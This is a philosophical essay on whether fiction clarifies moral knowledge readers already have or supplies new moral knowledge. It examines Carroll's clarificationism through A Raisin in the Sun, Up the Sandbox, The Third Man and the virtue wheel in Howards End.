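# Does Fiction Clarify Moral Knowledge or Supply It? Clarificationism and Acquisition Accounts

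## The two views and the question that divides them

Philosophers of art have long disagreed about whether people can learn about right and wrong from fiction and, if so, what kind of learning it is. Clarificationism is the American philosopher Noël Carroll's view that fiction typically deepens, connects and sharpens moral knowledge its audience already has, rather than adding new moral propositions. An acquisition account is any view on which fiction can give readers new moral knowledge, concepts or skills.

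The banality argument is the objection that readers must already know the moral truths in a work of fiction in order to follow the story. Baccarini (2010), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge*, illustrates it with Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, in which a former student, Raskolnikov, kills a pawnbroker and her sister. A reader who saw nothing wrong with murder could understand his fear of the police but not his need to confess. So a reader must already believe that murder is wrong to follow the novel, and it is hard to see how the book could have taught her this. Baccarini also uses the film *Der Untergang*, about Hitler's last days. Its viewers need to know beforehand what the Nazis believed, how much suffering their war caused, and that racial discrimination is wrong.

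Carroll accepts the premise of this objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art*, he thinks that narratives are always incomplete and that audiences fill the gaps partly from their own moral understanding. He finds it vastly improbable that anyone could write a substantial narrative of human affairs without calling on the audience's moral powers. When Emma makes a joke at Miss Bates's expense in *Emma*, for example, readers have to wince at it themselves, or Mr Knightley's later rebuke will seem unprompted.

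Carroll rejects the sceptic's next step, from "she already knew it" to "she gained nothing". People hold beliefs they have never compared and general rules whose scope they have never worked out, and a detailed story can help them do both. In one of Baccarini's examples, a viewer of the film *Born on the Fourth of July* who already values patriotism may come away thinking that it never meant blind support for her country. She had the concept beforehand, and she now has a better idea of what falls under it. The great attraction of this position is that Carroll doesn't have to explain how an invented event could be evidence for anything, because the viewer supplies the evidence herself.

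A defender of acquisition can grant all of this about what readers must bring, and deny that it settles what they can take away. Nobody can read a French novel without knowing French, and people learn French words from French novels all the time. "Murder is wrong" may be the price of entry to *Crime and Punishment* without being what the book has to offer. Beal (2018), in *Raskolnikov's Confession*, concentrates on fifteen pages in which Raskolnikov admits the killings to Sonya, a young woman who had been a close friend of one of his victims. He gives her seven distinct explanations of what he did and she rejects every one. Beal argues that each is true but incomplete. A reader could be entirely certain that murder is wrong and have no inkling that a man's reasons for a murder might stand in that relation to one another. (She might also have known it for years, from watching people explain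 themselves. The example is a contested one, and most of the good examples are.)

Carroll claims that fiction typically clarifies moral knowledge, while on the acquisition account it can supply new moral knowledge, so both views could be true. If one reader learned one new moral truth from one novel, the acquisition account would be right and Carroll's claim would still stand. The two sides still disagree about how common such readers are and how to describe what happened to any particular one, and most of that disagreement has to be settled case by case.

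### Kinds of knowledge, and understanding

Moral knowledge can be propositional, practical or experiential. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as that a promise binds or that a certain kind of joke humiliates people. Slugan (2024), in *What Counts as (Evidence of) Narrow Aesthetic Cognitivism*, distinguishes it from practical knowledge, such as knowing how to tie a tie, and from experiential knowledge, which is knowing what it is like to be in love or in mourning. Slugan sets moral knowledge aside, but his distinctions also apply to it. Noticing that a guest feels slighted is a common practical skill, though few people could write it down as rules. Knowing what it is like to depend on someone else's charity is experiential.

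Conceptual knowledge belongs beside these. Someone without the concept of complicity can't believe that she is complicit in anything, however many facts she has about her employer. Acquiring the concept lets her form a range of new beliefs, some of them false. She needs it to learn certain truths, but acquiring it isn't itself learning a truth.

These kinds of knowledge differ in how easily a reader can wrongly believe they have them. In *Literary Cognitivism*, Harold considers the suggestion that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* can show readers what work in the meatpacking industry is like. Readers certainly finish the novel believing that they know. Harold worries that this belief could be an illusion, because whatever confidence they are entitled to depends on Sinclair's research, which they learn about from outside the novel.

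Understanding is different again, and Carroll's view depends heavily on it. He uses "moral understanding" to mean the ability to apply and connect the moral principles and concepts one already has. Other philosophers define it through explanation. On the usual definition, which Maria Waggoner gives, a person understands that an act is wrong when she grasps the explanation of why it is wrong. *Clarifying Moral Understanding (2023)*, a chapter on film and television stories, draws on both Carroll and Alison Hills, for whom understanding involves knowing why something is true as well as knowing that it is. Nearly the same people have moral understanding under both definitions. Suppose two brothers know that it was wrong to read their sister's diary, one because his mother told him so and the other because he sees how much privacy matters to his sister. The second brother can also tell whether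 it is wrong to read her messages over her shoulder, while the first would have to ask his mother again.

So a person can gain understanding without coming to think any more acts wrong. Carroll needs this distinction to claim that a reader can gain something from a novel even if she already knew its moral. The gain may not show in her conduct, either. Waggoner argues that understanding deepens as a person grasps more of the reasons bearing on an act, including the reasons against doing what is right, and that deep understanding can therefore make the right act harder to do. How well a reader behaves after finishing a novel may therefore not measure what she got from it.

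### The wider claim that art can teach

The dispute is part of a larger one over aesthetic cognitivism, the claim that art can teach. Slugan quotes Berys Gaut's definition, which says that art can give people nontrivial knowledge and that its capacity to do so is part of what makes it good as art. Only the first claim matters for the dispute between Carroll and the acquisition accounts, since a novel could improve a reader's morals and still be a poor novel.

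In a 2000 survey of the field for the journal *Ethics*, Carroll observed that people went on judging art ethically throughout the years when philosophical theories of art had in effect suspended the practice. Levine quotes the passage on his website. Philosophers who defend cognitivism have since had to say what kind of knowledge readers get and what entitles them to call it knowledge.

Harold sorts the defenders by how they do the first job. Those he calls strong cognitivists think literature can be a basis for propositional knowledge. Carroll is one because he holds that some narratives work as arguments whose evidence lies in the reader's memories and intuitions. He answers sceptics partly by treating stories such as *The Third Man* and *Howards End* as thought experiments. Peter Kivy, another strong cognitivist, thinks readers treat a novel's themes as hypotheses and test them against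 their own experience, often in the days between sittings. Weak cognitivists think readers mainly gain something other than propositional knowledge. Cora Diamond thinks they learn a way of attending to the world, Martha Nussbaum thinks they perceive detail more finely, and John Gibson thinks they come to care about what they already knew.

This sorting does not match the division between clarification and acquisition. Carroll is a strong cognitivist who thinks readers mostly had the materials already. Gibson's reader also already knew what she now cares about, which puts Gibson close to Carroll, although Harold places them in opposite camps. Nussbaum could belong on either side, depending on whether the reader already had the ability for finer perception or has only now acquired it.

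Both views face objections. Jerome Stolnitz, the best-known sceptic, argued in 1992 that any truths in works of literature tend to be vague, and that when they are clear, the works cannot support them. Weak cognitivists avoid this objection by no longer requiring a clear proposition. But Harold points out that the more broadly they define the knowledge in question, the more plausible it is that readers get it and the less it matters that they do. Slugan argues that philosophers have neglected the experiments, and that the most recent analysis of how people form beliefs counts against fiction as an effective means of imparting them. His argument concerns beliefs about the non-moral world, so it doesn't directly challenge Carroll, and a clarificationist might even welcome it. It is more of a problem for someone who thinks novels regularly give readers new moral propositions.

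Gibson (2009), in *Literature and Knowledge*, makes a different complaint, that philosophers who defend literature by listing improvements in its readers, such as a better imagination or more sympathy, tell us about the readers and very little about the works. He compares them to a classics student who reads Plato's *Symposium* and reports having learnt a good deal of Attic Greek and some fine metaphors for drunkenness. The student did learn these things, but not from anything Plato was trying to convey. Gibson's complaint seems right as a constraint on theories of literary value. It has less force when the question is what a learner gained, since a skill she picked up by reading is hers whether or not the author meant her to have it. It is still useful for keeping the claim that she learned something while reading separate from the much stronger claim that the book taught it to her.

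### Four questions for any case

To decide between the two views over a particular reader and a particular story, one has to find out four things.

- What must she already have, in the way of beliefs, concepts and skills, to follow the story?
- What changes in her?
- Could she have derived the result from what she already accepted, once she had the events of the story?
- What warrants the result, so that it counts as knowledge and not just as a changed mind?

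Whether a person's moral conclusion is new doesn't settle whether she acquired moral knowledge or clarified what she already had, as an example that Baccarini takes from Christopher Cowley shows. A meat-eater visits a slaughterhouse and changes her mind about animals. Cowley treats this as a radical change in how she sees things, of a kind that comes only when facts and arguments have run out. Baccarini doubts that they had run out. On his reading, she already believed that it is wrong to inflict pain on harmless creatures and that people must oppose such cruelty. She also knew that the packaged meat at the butcher's came from such a creature, but she had never drawn the conclusion.

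A novel could take the place of the visit. A reader might finish *The Jungle*, with its chapter on the killing of the hogs, believing that she ought to oppose the trade that supplies her butcher. A defender of acquisition can say she acquired this belief from the novel, because she had never held it before. But Carroll can still count it as clarification, because it followed from what she already believed. Asking whether the belief is new therefore doesn't decide between the two views.

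A second reader knows the same facts about butchers but thinks that animals' pain doesn't count for anything. She reads the same chapter and ends with the same belief. The belief is new to both readers, but only the first could have derived it from existing beliefs. Either the book gave the second reader a moral premise she lacked or it pushed her into a conviction she has no grounds for. An acquisition account needs cases like hers in which the reader does have grounds for the new belief, and Carroll's view implies that such cases are unusual.

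Derivability has limits of its own. A student can accept axioms on the first day of a course without yet knowing a theorem that follows from them. Calling a conclusion derivable identifies its support but leaves open how much the story helped the reader see it. A reader who notices that her beliefs clash with her shopping may also revise the beliefs, deciding that cruelty to animals is not so bad after all. Whether she should change her beliefs or her shopping is a matter for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting particular moral judgments, principles and background beliefs until they cohere. Skills and feelings do not follow from premises, so for them the question must be whether the reader already had the ability, perhaps in pieces that she had never used together.

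The two views differ in how they bear on warrant. A conclusion that a reader derives from her own beliefs is as well warranted as those beliefs. García-Carpintero (2016), in *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*, quotes a passage by David Lewis that describes how this can succeed. People who have lived for a while have plenty of evidence that they have never appreciated. A story presents a proposition, they wonder whether it is also true outside the story, and sometimes "to ask the question is to know the answer". Tamar Gendler calls this process "narrative as factory" and contrasts it with "narrative as clearinghouse", in which readers accept something because they trust the author to have included truths in the book, much as they would accept testimony.

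A reader who couldn't have derived her conclusion beforehand can't rely on unappreciated evidence in this way, and trusting the author is weak support for a moral belief. A historian can check a novelist's account of a battle, but it is much less clear who could check a novelist's understanding of cruelty. Harold's example is William Styron's *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, a white author's novel about the leader of a slave rebellion. A reader might learn from it that even acts of kindness can be cruel under slavery. She might instead come away with a corrupted picture of slavery, and the two could feel the same to her.

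A harder underlying question is whether there is any moral knowledge. Shum (2017), in *Partial Evidence*, observes that anyone who claims that literature conveys moral knowledge already relies on some view of what morality consists in, formed independently of literature. Expressivists, for instance, hold that moral claims express attitudes and not beliefs, so they would say that the second reader of *The Jungle* had changed what she cares about. Most of the dispute would remain, because one can still ask whether her new attitude grew out of ones she already had and whether it is an improvement.

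All of these readers already had a working morality when they came to their books. Carroll's explanation of how stories function depends on this, because the audience uses its moral understanding to fill the gaps in a story. Someone with no moral beliefs would have nothing for a story to connect or sharpen. The acquisition accounts seem to leave more room for such a person, although she would still have to follow the story well enough to learn a first lesson from it. Both sides were writing about adults who read Dostoevsky and Austen, and neither view was designed to explain what a learner without a morality could gain from a story.

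## A Raisin in the Sun: connecting beliefs the audience already holds

Carroll (1998) set out clarificationism in *Art, Narrative, and Moral Understanding*, an essay about why people talk about stories in moral terms, a habit most never question. Audiences call characters virtuous or vicious and whole works racist or sexist. Carroll thinks this comes naturally because of the kind of thing a story is, and he uses the same explanation to account for how stories can improve people who already have a morality.

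### How a story puts old beliefs to work

The argument starts from the incompleteness of narratives and goes roughly like this.

1. Audiences fill the gaps in a story from their own beliefs and emotions, some of which are moral.
2. Filling them means applying general moral beliefs and feelings to particular people in a particular situation, which is practice in using them.
3. Practice of this kind can reorganise the beliefs. People may notice that one belief bears on another, or that a concept covers more than they had thought.

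Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun*, which opened on Broadway in 1959 and is one of Carroll's own examples, relies on its audience's moral beliefs and feelings from its first minutes. The Youngers, a Black family of five, live in a cramped apartment on Chicago's South Side and are waiting for an insurance cheque. Travis, who is ten or eleven, needs fifty cents for school. His mother, Ruth, says they don't have it. His father, Walter, stares at her as he gives Travis the fifty cents, then gives him another fifty for fruit or a taxi. No character explains what is wrong with this. The audience must already know that a father wants to look capable in front of his son, that a couple short of money need to agree about how to handle it, and that it is unkind to make your wife the mean one. People need this knowledge to see more than a man giving a child a dollar, and those who have it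 will both sympathise with Walter and wince at him.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The last is weaker, because practice often leaves beliefs unchanged. A melodrama in which the villain ties someone to a railway line exercises the audience's belief that murder is wrong without changing it. Carroll only needs the claim that stories *can* reorganise beliefs, but he then has to explain how the more useful ones do this. Baccarini collects several answers from Carroll's work. A story can offer a new paradigm case or a hard case, change which moral considerations a person puts first, lead her to reclassify something familiar, or connect beliefs she had kept apart. *A Raisin in the Sun* is Carroll's example of connecting beliefs.

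On this view, fiction improves understanding. Carroll describes understanding as a capacity "to manipulate what we know and to apply it with a sense of intelligibility", and in the same passage as the activity of refining what one knows and recognising how its parts connect. Engaging in the activity may not improve the capacity. If someone sees a connection vividly during the third act but has lost it by the time she leaves the theatre, it is doubtful that her capacity has improved much.

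### What a white theatregoer of 1959 had not put together

Carroll argues that the play's white audiences already believed that persons deserve equal treatment. Once they saw that the Youngers' hopes and family ties were no different from anyone else's, they could hardly avoid seeing that the principle covered Black Americans too.

It helps to write this out for one person. Imagine a white woman who lives in the suburbs, thinks of herself as fair-minded, and has never wondered much about who can buy a house on her street. Before the curtain goes up she believes three things:

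1. Anyone who can pay for a decent home for her family has a claim to buy it and live in it.
2. People have this claim because they are persons, who make plans, want something better for their children and mind being humiliated.
3. It is unfair to deny people something they have a claim to because of a trait that has nothing to do with the claim.

The play adds two more:

4. The Youngers make plans, want something better for Travis and mind being humiliated, and they can pay for a house.
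5. The white residents of the street where they have bought one want to keep them out because they are Black.

And from these it follows that:

6. The residents are treating the Youngers unfairly.

Hansberry gives plenty of support for the fourth premise before anyone mentions a house. The worn furniture was once chosen with care, and the family has moved a table or chair to hide bare places in the carpet. Beneatha, Walter's sister, wants to be a doctor. Walter says that he is thirty-five, that his son sleeps in the living room, and that all he has to give the boy is "stories about how rich white people live".

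The fifth premise is more interesting because the play's one white character denies it. Karl Lindner, representing the residents' association, offers the family more for the house than they paid and assures them that race prejudice doesn't enter into it. The audience has to work out that it does. This is another example of Carroll's point about incompleteness, and the play depends on the audience's inference here more than anywhere else.

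So far the theatregoer has reached a conclusion about people who don't exist. To bring anything home she needs two further premises:

7. Real Black families are like the Youngers in these respects.
8. Real white neighbourhoods, perhaps including hers, keep them out for the same reason.

Only then can she conclude:

9. Those neighbourhoods are treating real people unfairly.

An invented family can't establish either of the further premises, so Carroll's account works best if the theatregoer had half known both for years. There were real cases she could have known about. Hansberry's own family moved into a mostly white part of Chicago in 1937, and her mother had to prepare to defend them from violence. According to the film company Criterion, her father then fought the city's restrictive housing covenants all the way to a Supreme Court victory in 1940. If the theatregoer had no idea that such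 things happened, she might have learned it from the play, as people pick up facts from novels. Carroll can allow that, since he doubts that stories typically supply new *moral* propositions.

The claim that real Black families are like the Youngers is harder to fit into Carroll's account, which requires that theatregoers already believed it but neglected it. A theatregoer who sincerely doubted it held a false belief instead, and she could easily go home thinking that the Youngers were an exception. Carroll's account therefore fits an audience that was fairly decent and inattentive. It is less clear what the play could do for an audience with worse beliefs.

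The reviews give some idea of which premises people took from the play. Most white critics in 1959 praised its universality and wrote repeatedly that its characters were human beings who "happen to be" Negroes. These critics had plainly accepted that the Youngers were like anyone else, as Carroll would predict, but their reading conflicts with the fifth premise. If the family's colour is incidental, the residents have no apparent reason for wanting them out, and the play is about a family with money troubles and an ambitious son. A viewer who saw it that way would still find plenty to enjoy, as the Encyclopedia.com entry *Hansberry, Lorraine 1930-1965* calls it a drama as much about class as about race. *Inventing a Fishbowl* (Bernstein 1999) connects the play's critical reception with white supremacy, which is very different from the gentle enlightenment Carroll describes.

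Critics are not typical theatregoers, and a person can praise a play's universality while also drawing the right conclusion about her own neighborhood. Still, the reviews suggest that an audience could recognize the likeness between the Youngers and themselves and miss the discrimination. Harold, in *Audiences’ Role in Generating Moral Understanding*, complains that philosophers who write about moral learning usually treat audiences as passive recipients of a work's perspective and ignore their part in determining what it means. This complaint applies less to Carroll than to most, since he gives audiences such an active role, but his use of *A Raisin in the Sun* assumes that white audiences filled in the play in one particular way.

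### Up the Sandbox and the familiar arrangement

Carroll's other example, which doesn't rely on facts about strangers, is Anne Richardson Roiphe's 1970 novel *Up the Sandbox*, in which a housewife's fantasies alternate with her everyday life. As Baccarini reports it, the contrast leads readers to compare her life with her husband's and to see an injustice in what their culture had taught them to regard as normal.

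A reader of this novel probably already knew who did the laundry in her own house. She also believed that it is unfair for one person to give up her ambitions, without ever being asked, so that another can keep his. She had never applied this belief to marriage because she thought of marriage as just how families are. If she now calls the arrangement unjust, she is using only premises she held before she opened the book, and she can check the factual ones in her own home. This makes the novel a better example of pure clarification than *A Raisin in the Sun*.

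The case is harder if "that is how families are" was itself a moral belief. A reader who has never considered whether fairness applies between husband and wife can derive the conclusion from what she already accepts. But a reader who thinks it doesn't apply, because wives and husbands have different duties, has conflicting beliefs. The novel may make the conflict vivid to her, but she could resolve it by deciding that fairness matters less than she had supposed.

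Baccarini grants that clarification sometimes leads to important revisions of this sort. A person's concept of discrimination may become so much clearer that she recognizes racism or sex discrimination in things she had never thought of that way. He calls this clarification because it starts from her existing beliefs and adjusts them. That seems fair, but a defender of acquisition will ask at what point a clearer concept becomes a different one. Few people had heard the word "sexism" before the late 1960s, and some of Roiphe's first readers may have lacked the concept as well as the word.

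One way to decide is to ask the reader what she now thinks of her old opinion. If she says she used to be wrong about what was fair, she seems to have kept the concept and corrected how she applied it. If she says she used to mean something else by "fair", or had no way of thinking about the matter at all, an acquisition account describes her better. Most readers of *Up the Sandbox* seem more likely to give the first answer, although people are not always good judges of their own earlier thoughts.

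*A Raisin in the Sun* allows the same kind of reclassification. In the first scene Walter blames Black women for failing to build up their men, though Ruth has spent three years working in somebody's kitchen to help keep Beneatha in school. Parks (1995), in *In My Mother's House*, argues that a 1989 television production brings out Hansberry's feminist themes. Viewers of that broadcast could connect beliefs about work and marriage that many theatregoers in 1959 had left unconnected, though the script was much the same. Carroll should welcome this difference, because on his view the result depends on what each audience already believed. This dependence also means that the play can clarify different things for different audiences.

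### Has the theatregoer learned something new?

The woman from the suburbs left the play believing, for good reasons, that her neighbourhood treated Black families unfairly. This was true, and she hadn't believed it when she went in. On any ordinary account of knowledge, she now knows a moral proposition that she didn't know before.

This seems to conflict with Carroll's claim that in the standard case audiences don't acquire interesting, new propositional knowledge. Baccarini doesn't take a side on whether clarification produces only better understanding or new propositions as well. He refers readers to Conolly and Haydar's *Narrative art and moral knowledge* (2001), which discusses the problem.

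The objection to Carroll is that someone can accept premises without knowing a conclusion that follows from them, just as she can accept axioms without knowing every theorem they imply. The theatregoer already accepted the premises but hadn't drawn the conclusion, so she can gain knowledge by drawing it.

Carroll could reply that the theatregoer already believed it was unfair to keep Black families out of a neighbourhood, and that the play only led her to notice this. People do believe many things they have never put into words, such as that there are no pianos on the moon. One could test the reply by asking her about it before the performance. If she said, "Well, of course it's unfair, I've just never thought about it," then Carroll's description would suit her. But if she hesitated, or said that people have a right to choose their neighbours, it would be odd to insist that she had believed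 the opposite all along. The reply fits best the people who changed least, because someone who would have answered correctly before the performance had comparatively little to gain from the play.

He could also argue that the conclusion isn't "interesting" new knowledge, because it merely applies the familiar principle that persons deserve equal treatment. But this undersells his own example. Much moral progress has consisted of people who professed a principle of equality discovering whom they had left out of it. If such discoveries aren't interesting enough to count as new moral knowledge, it is hard to see why it should matter whether stories provide knowledge that does count.

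Carroll would do better to concede that the theatregoer acquired a new moral proposition. He can still say that clarificationism is a view about where its support came from, which was her own prior beliefs together with facts she could check. He seems to have moved in this direction in a later essay, "Art and the Moral Realm" (2004), where he allows that artworks can contribute propositional knowledge. If he concedes the point, his claim that stories don't typically add moral propositions holds only for principles, and not for judgments about particular practices, but he keeps his explanation of why the theatregoer is entitled to her conclusion.

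The theatregoer also gains more than a new proposition, which she could have got from a leaflet. Carroll compares what an audience gets to appreciating a chess move. A beginner can check that a move is legal, while a strong player sees how it affects the rest of the board. Similarly, the theatregoer may grasp how the unfairness of keeping the Youngers out bears on her other beliefs, such as what parents owe their children or what makes someone a good neighbour. Carroll adds that these beliefs then become more vivid and compelling to her. He also says that she may already have known the moral fact she comes to appreciate, so even the woman who gave the right answer in the lobby can gain this.

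### Knowing why

Nannicelli's 2023 chapter *Clarifying Moral Understanding* defends clarificationism partly by appeal to Hills's idea that moral understanding includes knowing why something is right or wrong. This idea helps explain the case of a theatregoer who already believed segregated housing was wrong because her minister had told her so, and who comes to see why it is wrong while watching the play.

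Unfortunately, it also brings back the propositional question. "Segregated housing is wrong because it denies people a home for reasons irrelevant to their claim to one" is a proposition, and the minister's pupil didn't know it before. Some philosophers think moral understanding just is moral knowledge of this explanatory kind. If they are right, a clarificationist who borrows from Hills has described audiences regularly acquiring propositional knowledge.

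Hills herself thinks understanding takes more than that. Someone can learn an explanation by heart from a reliable source and still be unable to put it in her own words or work out what it implies for a slightly different case. To test whether the minister's pupil understands, one would have to ask her about a case Hansberry didn't write about, such as a golf club that won't admit Jews. If she can only repeat what she heard about housing, she has gained a piece of knowledge but not the ability that Carroll's definition describes. She has that ability if she sees straight away what is wrong with the club and why.

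Carroll's account requires that the theatregoer already had the ability, since otherwise the play gave her a new moral skill and the acquisition account is correct. It seems reasonable to assume that she did. She could always tell when people were being unfair to a white family, and why, and at the play she used the same ability to judge the treatment of a Black family, which she would not have thought to do before.

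### Feelings that don't follow the argument

A person can draw the right conclusion about housing and still feel uneasy when a Black couple comes to view the house next door. Taylor (2009), in *Art, Education, and Witness; Or, How to Make Our Ideals Clear*, accepts Carroll's clarificationism but doubts that clearer concepts will do much to reduce the unease. He argues that people who grow up in a racialised society learn ready-made images and react to them before they deliberate.

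Taylor's main example is the 2006 film *The Last King of Scotland*, in which a young Scottish doctor becomes physician to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. Viewers readily accept the film's portrait of Amin as a madman. But the real Amin rose to the highest ranks of the British Empire's African military, built and kept political alliances, and ran a country for almost a decade. These things are hard to do without being rational. Taylor thinks a film like this can be morally useful *because* of its mistake, provided that viewers ask why they found the portrait so easy to accept. He wants them to examine themselves as perceivers, as well as their concepts.

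Taylor's objection counts against Carroll's claim that audiences gain understanding, as well as against any hope that they will behave better. On Carroll's definition, understanding is supposed to include applying one's concepts appropriately to particular cases. Someone who follows every step of the argument about the Youngers, and then takes a Black man on the station platform for a thief, has misapplied a concept before her principles could help her. Carroll could reply that he promised better understanding and never promised that audiences would stop being prejudiced, but his definition makes this defence difficult.

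Nannicelli's version of clarificationism has more to offer here because he thinks that screen stories can recalibrate viewers' emotional responses as well as clarify their moral knowledge. Spending two and a half hours hoping that Walter will turn down Lindner's money might change a person's unease in a way that an argument could not, though the effect might wear off. Taylor describes his own friendly amendment as a deeper project of clarification, and his view is probably closer to Nannicelli's than either is to the view that a clear grasp of the principle is enough.

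Nannicelli also expects the influence of such stories to be cumulative as a viewer's character develops. This is more believable than a sudden conversion during one play, especially for feelings, but it makes the view harder to check. Someone who saw the play in 1959, the film in 1961 and many other stories over the following decade also lived through the civil rights movement, and perhaps worked alongside Black colleagues for the first time. By 1970 she might well have understood much that she hadn't before, but no one, including her, could have said how much of that understanding came from the Youngers' story.

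## The Third Man and Howards End: stories as thought experiments

The suburban theatregoer at *A Raisin in the Sun* needed some facts about real neighbourhoods before the play could teach her anything about her own. Other lessons need far fewer facts. In *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002), a paper in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, Carroll compares works of literature with philosophers' made-up thought experiments. Philosophers claim to learn from these without checking whether the events happened.

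### Three sceptical arguments

Carroll is answering sceptics who make three arguments against the idea that we learn from literature. One is the banality argument, familiar from the case of *Crime and Punishment*. In Ian McEwan's *Saturday*, a neurosurgeon reads *Anna Karenina* and *Madame Bovary* because his daughter tells him to. He concludes that adultery is understandable but wrong and that women had a hard time in the nineteenth century. Reboul quotes him in *Narrative Fictions, rival realities and ethics* to show how trivial the lessons of great novels can sound when written down.

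The no-evidence argument is that knowledge requires evidence and novelists don't provide any. Baccarini gives the example of J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace*, set in South Africa after apartheid. A description like Coetzee's would need support in a court or a scientific journal, but his readers get only the description.

According to the no-argument argument, novelists don't give reasons either. A mathematician needs no evidence from the world, but she must prove her theorem. Novelists prove nothing and critics don't fault them for it, which suggests that neither group is trying to establish truths. Huemer, in *Power and Limits of a Picture*, quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap making a similar point about lyric poets, who don't try to refute the statements in each other's poems.

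Reboul doubts that a sceptic can object both that a novel's lessons are banal and that they lack evidence, since anyone who calls them truisms admits that they are true. But the sceptic can reply that readers got their evidence for the truisms elsewhere, so their knowledge doesn't come from the novel.

Carroll's modest direct answer to the banality argument is that it counts against the claim that literature *educates* people, but not against the claim that literature communicates general truths. He adds that what is obvious to moral philosophers may not be obvious to everyone else. Reboul calls this a poor defence, which seems right, because McEwan's neurosurgeon is no philosopher and he finds the lessons obvious too. Carroll does better when he asks why sceptics aim these arguments only at literature.

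### Philosophers tell stories too

In a 1971 article on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson asked each reader to imagine waking up in a hospital bed, connected to a famous violinist whose kidneys have failed. Music lovers have kidnapped the reader, who alone has the right blood type, and the violinist will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Most readers think they would be entitled to disconnect him. If they are correct, someone can have a right to life without having a right to use another person's body.

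All three sceptical arguments seem to apply to Thomson's story. Her readers must already believe that kidnapping is wrong and that people have a say over their own bodies. She has no evidence that any of it happened. Without the article around it, the story is a strange anecdote, not an argument. Carroll replies that if the sceptics' arguments refute novels, they also refute philosophers' thought experiments, and few philosophers are ready to give those up.

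Reboul calls this the unfairness argument and notes that it doesn't show that any of the three sceptical arguments is wrong. A philosopher who distrusts thought experiments could accept the comparison and reject both kinds of story. For the reply to work, Carroll has to show that philosophers' stories aren't open to the three arguments, and that literary stories are like philosophers' stories in the ways that matter.

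Philosophers' stories don't need evidence from actual events because the claims they test cover possible cases as well as actual ones. For example, one possible exception refutes the claim that a right to life always includes a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. An imaginary black swan doesn't refute the claim that all swans are white, because that claim is only about actual swans. Carroll says that thought experiments give people conceptual knowledge, which is knowledge of what a concept covers and what follows from it. This knowledge doesn't depend on what has happened in the world.

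His answer to the no-argument argument is that the argument takes place in the reader's head. Thomson describes the violinist, but her readers have to judge for themselves that it's all right to disconnect him, and recognize that this judgment conflicts with something they used to say about the right to life. Philosophers call this way of teaching maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery, because the teacher only helps to deliver a conclusion that the learner produces. On this view, a sceptic who searches a novel for premises and a conclusion is looking in the wrong place, because the author may have written down only the case.

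### The Third Man as a counterexample

Carol Reed's film *The Third Man* (1949), which Graham Greene wrote, is set in Vienna just after the war. Holly Martins, an American who writes cheap Westerns, arrives to stay with his old friend Harry Lime and is told that Lime has just died. Lime is alive, and has been making money by selling diluted penicillin. A British officer, Major Calloway, takes Martins to see the children who were treated with it. Reed shows the adults looking down into the cots but never the children, so viewers have to imagine them. Martins then helps to trap Lime and, at the end of a chase, shoots him in the sewers.

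Carroll treats the story as a counterexample to a 1938 remark by the novelist E. M. Forster, who hoped that if he had to betray either his country or his friend, he would have the courage to betray his country. A viewer might accept a strong version of this, on which loyalty to a friend comes before any wider duty. When she watches Martins in the hospital, she wants him to help Calloway, and on reflection she still believes he should. Nobody in the film mentions her principle, but it conflicts with her judgment about Martins, so she gives up the principle or adds an exception.

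The film doesn't quite answer Forster, because Martins, an American helping a British officer protect Viennese children, never has to choose between his friend and his country. Forster was also expressing a hope about himself and didn't say that everyone should do the same. The film is more of a problem for the general principle, and Baccarini states the lesson generally, as the discovery that people don't always have a duty to help their friends.

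Put like that, the lesson sounds banal again. Hardly anyone thinks that you should help a friend who poisons children, so the film refutes no principle that most viewers held. They might still learn something from asking *why* Martins may betray Lime. The reason could be what Lime did to the children, but Lime has also treated his friends badly. He let Martins mourn him, and he betrayed his lover, Anna, to the Russians. A viewer could decide that Lime had stopped being a friend to anyone, in which case Martins owed him nothing and the viewer can keep the strong principle about loyalty. Each explanation reconciles the same judgment with the viewer's other beliefs, but the two would lead to different advice about a friend who is loyal to you and dreadful to everyone else.

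Viewers can also resist the judgment. Anna knows what Lime has done and refuses to help catch him. In the last shot she walks down a cemetery avenue towards Martins and passes him without a glance. Someone who sides with her may conclude that Lime had to be stopped but that his friends should have left it to others. So the film is a good counterexample for viewers who held the strong principle and agree with Martins.

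### The virtue wheel in Howards End

A counterexample can show someone that she was wrong without giving her anything better to believe. Carroll thinks stories also help more constructively, through what he calls a virtue wheel, a cast of characters who show a virtue in contrasting degrees and forms. His main example is Forster's *Howards End* (1910), where the virtues are imagination and practicality. The characters belong to two families, the cultivated Schlegels, who live on inherited money, and the Wilcoxes, who are in business.

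Margaret Schlegel marries the widowed Henry Wilcox. She and her sister Helen have befriended Leonard Bast, a poor clerk who is trying to educate himself. Henry remarks that Leonard's employer is about to fail. The sisters pass this on, and Leonard leaves for a lower-paid job, which he soon loses. His old firm turns out to be sound.

| Character | Imagination | Practicality | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
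| Margaret Schlegel | Strong | Strong | Understands both families, and keeps a household going while they quarrel |
| Helen Schlegel | Strong | Weak | Brings the hungry Basts to a Wilcox wedding to confront Henry; later offers Leonard £5,000, which he refuses |
| Tibby Schlegel | Real, but spent on books and music | Weak | Wants no profession and takes little interest in people |
| Henry Wilcox | Weak | Strong | Does well in business, and accepts no responsibility for what his tip did to Leonard |
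| Charles Wilcox | Very weak | Cruder than his father's | Hits Leonard with the flat of a sword; Leonard's heart fails and Charles goes to prison |
| Evie Wilcox | Very weak | Adequate within a small circle | Is brisk, sporty and good with dogs, and notices little about the people around her |

Readers learn from the wheel of virtue mainly by comparing characters who differ in one respect. Helen and Margaret had the same upbringing and both feel for Leonard, so a reader who loved Helen's generosity and is dismayed by its results can ask what Margaret has that Helen lacks. Tibby is as cultured as his sisters, which makes it easier to see that Helen's imagination is a moral quality and his mostly isn't. Among the Wilcoxes, Charles resembles Henry but lacks his competence. Forster doesn't let readers dismiss that competence, since he has Margaret remind Helen that without people like the Wilcoxes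 there would be no trains or ships to carry literary people about.

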